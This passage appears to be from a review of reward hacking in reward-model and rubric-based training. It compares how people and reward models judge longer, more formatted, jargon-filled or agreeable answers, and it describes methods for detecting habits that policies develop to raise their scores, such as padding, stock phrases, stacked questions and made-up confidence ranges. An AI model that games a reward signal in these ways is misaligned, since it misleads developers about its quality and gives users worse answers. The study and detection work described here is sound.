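The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, the correlation between length and the share of "contains something" criteria met was 0.525 across checkpoints. For criteria that penalize errors and unwanted content, it was almost exactly zero. Length and rubric scores both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated, so the 0.525 doesn't mean that length explains 52.5% of the gain. Comparing answers to the same prompt from the same checkpoint would be a better test of whether longer answers meet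 more criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and found that incorrect claims became more common as the rubric score rose. The share of claims that were wrong barely changed with the score, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims. They compared answers within each prompt because pooling all the prompts had given a misleading result. In the pooled data, answers that met more criteria seemed to contain as many incorrect claims or fewer, but hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which hides what happens during training.

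The three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained policy's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but almost three points lower for conciseness and one point lower overall. The safety rating also fell slightly, although the answers contained many disclaimers. The instructions for judging without the rubric were to penalize padding and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, which may have affected the size of the reversal.

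The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, and they trained each configuration only once. An experiment with a known bias can test such estimates more directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment where researchers add chosen biases to the judge and can see when the policy begins to exploit them. A developer could likewise add a fixed bonus for bold text, calculate how much reward the policy gained from it, and check whether a regression on length, lists and bold gives the same answer.

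## How often the flagged features improve an answer

A regression can attribute most of a reward gain to longer answers, but it doesn't measure whether those answers are worse. To find out, researchers have asked people to compare rewritten answers. A few have also tested whether some versions help readers understand more or make better decisions.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

The most direct evidence comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because people and reward models judged the same counterfactual pairs. The pairs cover length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For the first three, the researchers took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on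 language technology, where a good answer has to be specific.

GPT-4o answered each prompt and then rewrote its answer to add the feature. For length, the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Comparing this rewrite with the original would also have measured side effects of rewriting, such as smoother wording. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the answer again to remove the feature, and this second rewrite was used as the version without the feature.

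Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions required expertise. Four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

| Feature added | Pairs with a clear majority | People chose the version with the feature | Reward models chose it |
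|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89 | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Structure | 95 | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | about 50% | slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | 98 | much less often than the reward models | about 61% |

The reward models chose longer answers almost twice as often as people did, and answers with jargon more than twice as often. But people and the reward models favored structured answers equally.

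Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual pairs, so the researchers also counted how often the two verdicts differed. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a reward model prefers the version with the feature in pair $i$, and $h_i$ be 1 if most people do. The disagreement rate, which the paper calls miscalibration, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

If the reward models' choices on the jargon pairs had been unrelated to people's, the two would have differed on 48.5% of pairs, given how often each chose jargon. They actually differed on more than half, so the reward models apparently did not distinguish the uses of jargon people would accept from those they would not. On the structure pairs, unrelated choices would have differed 18.8% of the time, and the two actually differed 12.6% of the time, so some of their agreement went beyond a shared preference for lists.

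The judges often disagreed as well. The paper scores a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, then averages over the pairs. Three people tossing coins would score 75%. The vagueness pairs scored 85.7% and the structure pairs 80.7%, but the length pairs scored only 71.9%, so about 16% of the length verdicts were unanimous. A score below 75% is possible because the third judge may have voted for a tie. People disliked the longer versions on average, but three judges are too few to establish whether a particular long answer was worse.

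The rewrites didn't always isolate one feature. In the paper's example of added length, a 10-word answer about exercise becomes a 41-word one that recommends 30 minutes a day and replaces "stress" with "cortisol levels associated with stress", so it adds information and jargon as well as words. The structure rewrites may have added headers or bold text along with lists, so the 89.5% can't be attributed to lists alone. The appendix also prints the wrong instruction for removing structure, which is to remove agreeable language instead. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers gave GPT-4o that instruction, some of the plain versions may have kept their structure.

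### Error rates for simple rules

These preferences give an error rate for each rule. A rule that treats the longer answer as worse is wrong whenever people prefer the longer one, which happened in 30 of the 89 length pairs. The next table compares the error rates on rewritten pairs with those in ordinary preference data. Singhal and colleagues calculated the length figures for ordinary data, using WebGPT and Stack, and the other two come from 2,500 of the Skywork pairs.

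| Rule | Errors on rewritten pairs | 95% interval | Errors in ordinary preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer with more jargon is worse | 20.9% | 14–30% | 54.4% |
| The longer answer is worse | 33.7% | 25–44% | 55.7% (WebGPT), 59.6% (Stack) |
| The structured answer is worse | 89.5% | 82–94% | 65.5% |

On the rewritten pairs, the length rule is wrong about a third of the time and the jargon rule about a fifth. On ordinary pairs, both do slightly worse than chance. This is probably because a rewrite adds words or technical terms to an answer that was already complete, while in ordinary data the longer or more technical answer often comes from a model that could add more useful content. In the Skywork pairs, however, the correlation between length and the recorded choice was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, so longer answers presumably tended to lose there too.

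A flag's error rate during training therefore depends on why the answers changed. Suppose half of a policy's longer answers contain padding like GPT-4o's, and for the other half, people prefer the longer version 70% of the time. The length rule would then err on 52% of the answers. A developer can estimate this mix by reading a sample of flagged answers, but can't assume that the 33.7% error rate applies.

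The list rule does badly in both settings. In the Skywork data, the structured answer won 65.5% of the comparisons in which only one answer had structure. This figure combines questions that call for a list with questions that don't. GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as lists, and a regular expression would have classified some differently, but no plausible correction would bring the error rate near that of the jargon rule. A developer who wants to catch excessive lists needs one of the narrower rules described earlier, such as a limit relative to the reference policy's answers.

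*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tested what happens when a reward model learns these rules. The researchers had GPT-4o add a feature to the rejected answer in Skywork pairs, then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 altered pairs per feature. The table shows the effect in percentage points.

| Feature penalised | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the disagreement |
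|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The training reduced the preference for every feature, but it clearly reduced the reward models' disagreement with people only for vagueness and jargon, which people usually disliked. For length, the preference fell by 15 points but the disagreement hardly changed, because the reward models learned to choose long answers less often without learning which ones people wanted. For structure, the disagreement may have grown, although the interval includes zero. A rule-based penalty seems to help only if people usually dislike the feature it penalizes.

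The sycophancy pairs show the danger of using another model as the gold judgement. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who relied on those models would conclude that agreeing with the user usually improves an answer.

### Votes against longer, more formatted answers

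The rewritten pairs are artificial, so it helps to test reward models on real answers too. *BiasReducer* does this with Arena-StyleConflict, the set of real votes mentioned earlier, where people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. The set's 1,000 pairs come from English conversations with a single question, no code and a clear winner, in a public collection of about 140,000 Arena votes.

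| Reward model | Agrees with people |
|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 22.9% |
| GRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 50.7% |
| Average | 32.8% |

Four of the five did worse than chance. The Skywork model belongs to the same family as three of the models that penalised padded maths solutions in Fein and colleagues' experiment, so a reward model can penalise padding in one setting and still score the longer answer higher in ordinary chat.

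The low scores don't prove that length or markdown caused the errors. In every pair in the set, people preferred the less elaborate answer, so a reward model that chose the elaborate answer 60% of the time for reasons unrelated to people's choices would score 40%. Even a good reward model could score below its usual level if elaborate answers are better on average. A fair test would also include pairs where people preferred the elaborate answer, as Bu and colleagues' test did.

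The same selection makes the set useless for measuring a flag's error rate. A rule that always rejects the longer answer would score 100% on it. To know how the rule performs in practice, a developer needs to know how common such pairs are, and the paper doesn't report this. The 1,000 pairs are a sample from a larger number, so the only certainty is that such pairs make up at least about 0.7% of the votes.

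The true share is probably much higher. Arena's length coefficient implies that an answer one standard deviation shorter wins about 44% of votes between otherwise equal models. If that holds for pairs with a length ratio of 1.3 or more, people prefer the shorter answer in roughly four cases out of ten. This estimate ignores markdown, ties and differences in model strength. It suggests that style and preference often conflict, but that the rule "longer is worse" would be wrong slightly more often than right on these votes.

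*BiasReducer*'s training runs give some idea of whether the extra words a biased reward model encourages improve an answer. The researchers trained two small policies with GRPO against the Mistral reward model, before and after editing it to rely less on features such as length. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Stage | Average words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
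| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 274 | 4.24 |
| | Trained on the original reward model | 331 | 4.29 |
| | Trained on the edited reward model | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 301 | 3.85 |
| | Trained on the original reward model | 318 | 4.02 |
| | Trained on the edited reward model | 291 | 4.01 |

Under the original reward model, Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with almost no gain in quality. Under the edited one, Qwen's answers were shorter and scored higher, and Llama's reached the same quality with 27 fewer words. A length flag would have been useful on the two original runs. However, the quality scores come from a single judge model, and the edit also changed how the reward model scored other features.

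### Length and what readers learn

People can prefer an answer that doesn't help them, so comprehension tests and practical tasks measure the benefit more directly than preferences do. Most of these tests and tasks use websites or medical documents rather than chatbot answers, but they vary the same features.

*How Users Read on the Web* (Nielsen, 1997) describes an experiment in which Nielsen and John Morkes wrote five versions of a website about Nebraska and gave users the same tasks on each. The original used promotional language, such as "internationally recognized attractions". A concise version with about half the words scored 58% higher on overall usability. A version that kept the original wording but used bulleted lists and a layout that was easier to scan scored 47% higher. A version that only made the language neutral scored 27% higher, and one with all three changes scored 124%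 higher.

Users of the neutral version did better on task time, errors, memory and knowledge of the site's structure, even though it contained the same facts. Nielsen conjectures that readers spend effort filtering out exaggeration. If so, self-praise in a chatbot's answer could take effort to filter out as well as time to read. The results for the concise version are harder to interpret because it also left out facts. Its sample paragraph names six attractions but drops their visitor numbers. That helps someone who wants a place to visit, but someone who wants to know which attraction is the most popular can no longer find out.

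Medical researchers have tested larger cuts on consent forms for clinical trials. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) compared two forms at 154 clinics that were recruiting people with HIV for a real trial. Half the clinics used a standard form of 5,927 words. The others used a concise one of 1,821 words with simpler sentences, less repetition, and more tables and bullets. Among 4,229 people who answered a survey, 82% of those with the standard form and 80.2% of those with the concise form understood that chance would decide their treatment. Total comprehension and satisfaction didn't differ significantly either.

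By that test, about 4,000 words made no measurable difference. However, clinic staff also explained the trial in person, often for an hour or more, which may have made up for anything missing from the shorter form. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) removed this influence in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* by having 334 American adults read a form online and then answer 14 questions without looking back at it.

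| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Questions answered correctly | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

The medium form did best, and the long and short forms didn't differ significantly. Length alone can't explain the medium form's lead over the long one, because the researchers also simplified the medium form's language and added tables and timelines. The medium and short forms are closer in style, so the 10-point gap between them is better evidence that the short form left out too much. Readers of the short form were also more likely to want further information about the study's procedures.

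More than 93% of readers in each of the three groups felt well informed, including those in the group that got a third of the questions wrong. If the researchers had asked only whether the form had informed people, they would have found no difference between the groups.

### Longer explanations from AI systems

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. In the part of the study that varied explanation length, 179 people saw answers to academic or trivia questions with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none.

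People were more confident that an answer was right when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a participant gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 with guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference the analysis attributed to chance. In a related experiment with the models' default explanations, people scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it was missing from the explanations.

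This result suggests one reason preference data may favour length. An annotator who can't check an answer may trust the longer one more and choose it, whether or not it is right. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to score explanations by how persuasive they are. Most participants lacked the knowledge to evaluate the academic questions, so the result may not apply to experts or to people who can look things up.

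Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch mistakes more easily in answers of some lengths than others in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, and seven ended with a planted error, a conclusion that didn't follow from the reasoning.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers recognised | 95% interval | Right answers recognised |
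|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% |

The pattern resembles the consent-form result, but the evidence is much weaker. The seven wrong answers were split among three lengths, leaving only two or three questions per group, so the medium answers may have had the most obvious errors by chance. Each question also had only one answer, so the experiment never compared a long and a short answer to the same question. The "long" answers were at most 150 words, not much longer than the inflated rice answer.

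### Layout and understanding

It is easier to hold content constant when testing layout than when testing length. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 people in the United Kingdom information about the benefits and harms of either antibiotics for ear infections or a flu vaccine. Half saw the information in a table and half saw it in prose. Both groups could look at the information while answering 12 questions.

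People given the table answered more questions correctly than people given prose, by 0.39 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the table group would outscore one from the prose group about 61% of the time. After six weeks, the table group remembered slightly more (0.12 standard deviations, or about 53%). The benefit appeared at every level of education and numeracy. Readers found the table more engaging, but they didn't feel better informed or trust it more.

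The benefit of a table may depend on the content. A systematic review, *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, includes three comparisons of tables with prose. For ear infections with and without antibiotics, readers of a table got 85% of the questions right and readers of prose 72%. For the outlook after prostate cancer, the figures were 61% and 64%, and for breast cancer 60% and 61%. Tables seem to help when readers have to compare options, as they did in the ear-infection study and in the trial by Brick and colleagues, but three comparisons are too few to confirm this.

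The results for other summaries of medical research are similar. *Plain language summaries*, another systematic review, describes an experiment in which a more structured format improved readers' knowledge. The new format also presented results as numbers, so structure may not explain all of the improvement. In *Comparison of blogshots with plain language summaries of Cochrane systematic reviews*, 238 people read either ordinary summaries or blogshots, which present a finding in a single image for social media. Blogshot readers answered 7.0 of 8 questions correctly, compared with 6.5 for the others, but rated their format no higher.

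What people prefer therefore doesn't always match what helps them. Long explanations gained people's trust but didn't improve their judgement. Blogshots improved understanding but were no more popular. Preference and benefit mostly agree on structure. People preferred structured answers in the rewritten pairs, and structured layouts either improved comprehension or made little difference. None of these studies tested a bulleted argument, bold text on its own, or formatting as dense as a policy might produce after training against a biased reward model.

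A developer can run a small comprehension test on the policy's own answers. It needs prompts with facts that readers should learn, two versions of each answer, and one question per reader. The test needs about 300 readers per version to detect a rise from 69% to 79% correct, the gap between the short and medium consent forms. Asking each reader several questions would reduce that number. The test costs more than collecting preferences, so it is best reserved for a feature that has increased sharply and that people seem to like.

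### Effects by feature and type of prompt

The ratings below depend on the measure in the last column, and a feature that usually helps can still make a particular answer worse.

| Feature | Type of prompt | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added length without a need for detail | Short general question | Usually hurts | Preference: people chose it in 34% of pairs |
| Added detail | Question that calls for a full answer | Usually helps | GPT-4o's preference on length-sensitive prompts |
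| Longer explanation | Question the reader can't check | Usually hurts | Readers became more confident but no better at recognising errors |
| Repetition | Any | Unknown | Concise consent forms had less of it, but differed in other ways too |
| Lists and similar structure | Short general question | Usually helps | Preference: people chose it in 89.5% of pairs |
| Lists | Argument whose steps depend on each other | Unknown | No reader test among these studies |
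| Table | Comparison of options on several outcomes | Usually helps | Comprehension |
| Table | Outlook for a single illness | Unknown | Two comparisons found no clear difference |
| Bold text, headers or emoji alone | Any | Unknown | No reader test among these studies |
| Jargon | Short general question | Usually hurts | Preference: people chose it in 21% of pairs |
| Jargon | Specialist's question | Unknown | Ordinary preference data don't separate specialists from others |
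| Vague overview | Technical research question | Usually hurts | Preference of three expert judges |
| Agreement with the user | Prompt that expresses an opinion | Unknown | People were evenly split, and liking agreement doesn't show that it helps |
| First-person hedge | Hard question the reader can look up | Usually helps | Accuracy in the medical experiment, where half the answers were wrong |

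## Which exploits the rules miss

A fixed rule catches a habit only if a developer thought of it beforehand and could describe it as a count or a string. Few developers would have put "galactic" on a list of suspicious words, and a word count can't measure whether a patient wanted the explanation a counsellor gave. Baldo and colleagues provide the fullest record of such habits. They had a language model look for new ones throughout training and write a penalty for each.

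### Penalties written during training

Their method, Dynalize, adds two models to an ordinary training run. Every five steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their reward scores and which answers scored above average for their prompt. It looks for a flaw that the high-scoring answers share and describes it in a sentence or two. If no existing penalty covers the flaw, the description joins a list of active penalties, which can grow by one per round. A smaller model then checks every training answer against the whole list, and the reward becomes

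$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each habit costs $\lambda = 0.5$ points. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the first, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply in real conversations, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the benchmark for this task, MindEval, a judge model rates conversations with 50 simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 6. In the second task, the policy wrote short stories, and a creative-writing benchmark scored them from 0 to 100.

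| Task | Training | Benchmark peak | Benchmark at step 200 | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, the policy trained with penalties scored lower on the reward model and higher on the benchmark. Its benchmark score also fell after the peak, so the penalties reduced the decline without stopping it.

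GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so it might have favoured a policy trained with its own penalties. To check this, the researchers had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, the gap between the two policies was 0.46 and 0.64 points on these models' ratings, compared with 0.45 on GLM 5.2's. The researchers did not check the story ratings this way, and the comparison for each task uses only one run per method.

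About half of the counselling gap came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid templates. The reward-only policy scored 2.52 on it and the penalised policy scored 3.66. Their scores on clinical accuracy were much closer, at 3.54 and 3.73. The penalties seem to have improved the style of the replies more than their clinical content.

By the end of the reward-only run, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that GLM 5.2 had found, and the average reply showed more than four. "Okay" openings reached about 60% of replies without penalties. They also spread in the penalised run until a penalty that explicitly covered them took effect.

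The story-writing policy also developed habits in the reasoning it produced before its answer. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. A rule applied only to the finished story would miss this.

### Which of the 20 penalties a rule could replace

The table sorts the 20 counselling penalties by how well a count or string search could catch the habit each one targets. I sorted them based on their wording, and Baldo and colleagues did not test such rules.

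| A rule would catch | Number of penalties | Habits |
|---|---|---|
| Most cases | 2 | Filler openings such as "Okay, so"; em dashes between nearly every clause |
| Some cases | 7 | Several questions at once; long restatements before a question; disclaimers before an observation; hedged questions; menus of options; unprompted turns to future plans; repeated reassurance that the patient needn't do an exercise perfectly |
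| Few or no cases | 11 | Unrequested explanation (five penalties); crediting the patient with an insight they haven't expressed; elaborate paraphrase; convoluted hypothetical questions; commentary on the conversation itself; reassurance that an exercise won't be a burden; overly detailed instructions |

Question marks are a poor guide to the number of questions in a reply. A rule that counts them would miss "What happened, how did you feel, and what did you do next?", which contains three questions but only one question mark. It could also wrongly flag "Did you sleep? Did you get any rest at all?", which is roughly one question. The rule would catch many stacked questions, but someone would have to read the replies to find the others.

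Unrequested explanation is even harder for rules to catch, because whether an explanation is padding depends on what the patient said. Three sentences on how slow breathing calms the nervous system are padding if the patient has just agreed to try it, but not if the patient asked how it works.

Judging by their descriptions, 14 of the 20 penalties concern added length or padding. A length flag might well have fired on the reward-only run, whose replies got longer, but the developers would not have learned from it what to remove. The penalties may focus on length partly because the instructions to GLM 5.2 listed length inflation, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical examples of reward hacking.

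A reading model also has weaknesses. GLM 5.2 wrote five overlapping penalties for unrequested explanation, although a separate check was supposed to remove duplicates. If all five were active at once, a single explanation could reduce the reward by 2.5 points, which is large compared with an average reward of about 1. The model was also late to penalize some simple habits. It added a penalty for filler openings at step 47 and one for em dashes at step 152, whereas a string rule could have run from the first step.

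In one exchange, a patient says that his wife made him smile that day, because he met her after a dental appointment and they had ice cream. The reward-only policy praised the way he had framed this, asked what she was like "on that first date", and then offered to change the subject. A phrase list could catch the compliment, and a question count could catch the two questions. But neither rule would catch the worst fault, which is that the policy mistook an outing with his wife for a first date, and none of the 20 penalties covers it.

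Rules could catch a few of the 15 penalties that the story-writing run produced. A length limit would flag stories that run far past 2,000 words, a check for unexpected characters would find stray Chinese text, and an n-gram search could find a line from the prompt that the story keeps repeating. But no rule based on counting could detect a villain who reforms after one short speech, or a twist in which the hero's harmful act turns out to have saved lives.

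The word "galactic" spread to almost every story under reward-only training, but it appears in none of these penalties. The closest penalty applies to plots that raise the stakes to a cosmic scale. The reading model finds repeated ideas, so it makes sense to also run the phrase-frequency comparison described earlier to find repeated wording.

### New habits after a correction

Baldo and colleagues tested whether a developer could fix the reward model once and then train without penalties. They built about 15,000 preference pairs from the counselling run. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and had a high score from the original reward model, while the other reply triggered at least one penalty. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original ones. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

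When a policy was trained on the new reward model alone, its MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, GLM 5.2 found 15 habits, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. By my count, at least six of the 15 closely match earlier ones, including one, stacked questions, that has the same name in both sets.

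The new habits included one-word replies such as "Night.", generic sign-offs, and asking how an exercise felt before the patient had tried it. The one-word replies are the opposite of the original problem, and only a length rule with a lower limit could catch them. The preferred replies in the new pairs contained none of the listed padding, so the reward model may have learned to score short replies too highly, like the newer reward models in the padding experiment by Fein and colleagues.

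Scoring longer conversations didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones in its context, so it could have penalized a policy that kept saying "Okay". The benchmark score still rose and then fell under reward-only training, and some of the same patterns returned, including stacked questions and menus of options.

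### Countable habits that nobody listed

Many habits the rules don't list are easy to count once someone has noticed them. Wang and colleagues studied such cases in CHERRL, their test environment for training on rubrics. One judge model scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 points if the answer has a feature the researchers chose. The four features were particular words, a certain tone in the closing lines, self-praise, and a fixed structure. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, instruction following and health questions.

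Reward hacking developed in six of the eight runs. In one, the policy filled its answers with "empower" and related words, and in another it kept ending them with phrases such as "feel free to ask". Wang and colleagues could detect both with simple text patterns because they knew which bias they had added, but a list of stock phrases like "Great question!" and "It's important to note" would have missed them.

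Some of the habits hurt the model's performance on a health benchmark. It scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias. It scored 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise and 44.4 with the bonus for particular words. Kimi K2's ban on self-praise might have prevented the first loss but would not have prevented the second.

Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In three of the six runs it began after step 300, so a check at step 200 would have found nothing. Habits that accompanied good answers early in training tended to take hold sooner. The researchers measured the link between habits and good answers with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a habit is more common in successful answers. On health questions, it was 1.02 for the closing tone, which took hold at step 68, and 0.57 for self-praise, which took hold at step 460. The association rests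 on six runs, but it suggests the earliest habits may also be the easiest to mistake for real improvement.

Wang and colleagues built a detection agent to find habits without knowing the bias. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a habit that might explain the difference, and searched the steps in between for the point where that habit became established. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of that point was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three samples at each of 16 fixed steps and assessed each step separately, detected hacking in only three runs.

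The agent did better because it compared answers over time, which a phrase-frequency rule can also do. But all six habits left visible signs in the text, and Wang and colleagues caution that detecting subtler exploits may require closer comparison of meaning or a human reader.

### Habits with no reliable marker

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found subtler habits by training a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as restating the user's situation. To test the explanation, another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if these edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one.

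The researchers applied the explainer to 50 pairs of answers scored by a Mistral reward model, filtered the explanations with this test, and grouped those that seemed unrelated to quality into six habits. They illustrated each habit by rewriting the short answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy." It replies to a user who says that a model used to achieve 68% accuracy and should now achieve about 70%, give or take 2 points, and asks what to expect. The last column is my own assessment.

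| Habit | Change to the answer | What a rule could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Makes the same point again after "In other words" | Length and repetition |
| Polished style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" | Longer words, at most |
| Restating the context | Mentions the earlier 68% and the update first | Overlap with the prompt |
| Broader scope | Brings in precision and recall, two other measures | Length, but not relevance |
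| Firmer wording | Replaces "can" with "should" | A word too common to flag |
| Precise uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" | A number, but not whether it has any basis |

The last habit, making up a confidence range, is hard for a hedge rule to catch. The range looks like calibrated uncertainty and is more specific than "results may vary", so a rule that favours specific hedges would not flag it. A reader has to check the user's figures to see that they don't support a range of 80–90%.

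These six habits are best treated as candidate exploits, because He et al. did not train a policy to see whether it would adopt them and relied on language models to decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality. The explainer is also often wrong. Across three reward models, only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed the two-way test, although GPT-4o did worse, at 35% to 38%.

The researchers also trained the Mistral reward model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the habits. The model's score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't require examples of the habits.

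### Preference for a model's style

A reward model can also favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing, even if no single phrase gives it away. Fein and colleagues looked for this by calculating how likely each answer was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For model $m$, the measure is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x), \qquad s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

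Dividing by the number of bytes makes values comparable between models that split text into different tokens. Subtracting the median of the other models removes much of what makes an answer predictable to any model, such as common words. A high value therefore means the answer is unusually typical of model $m$.

The researchers calculated this for 4,800 answers and correlated it with the scores of the five reward models they had tested for other biases. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. Correlations of that size correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers rank. The newest reward models were about as sensitive as the oldest.

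Fein and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward or against particular styles. Quality could explain part of it, since answers typical of a stronger model may also be better. The correlations also compare scores across prompts, and they don't show that a policy would learn to imitate the favoured style. If it did, the counts of words, lists and stock phrases could all stay the same. A developer could look for such a shift by calculating the same measure for answers to the same prompts before and after training. This needs no human labels but requires running several language models.

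### When the number of flags falls

When training suppresses an exploit that a rule measures perfectly, the model can develop another that the rule doesn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token, using three penalty strengths, including zero, and four runs at each. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, so a length flag would have shown an improvement. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. One plausible reason is that deleting a hedge shortens an answer and also raises its score from a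 reward model that marks hedged answers down. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction had worked. The researchers also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after training. A falling flag count therefore doesn't prove that exploitation has fallen, and developers also need to measure accuracy, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's own answers.
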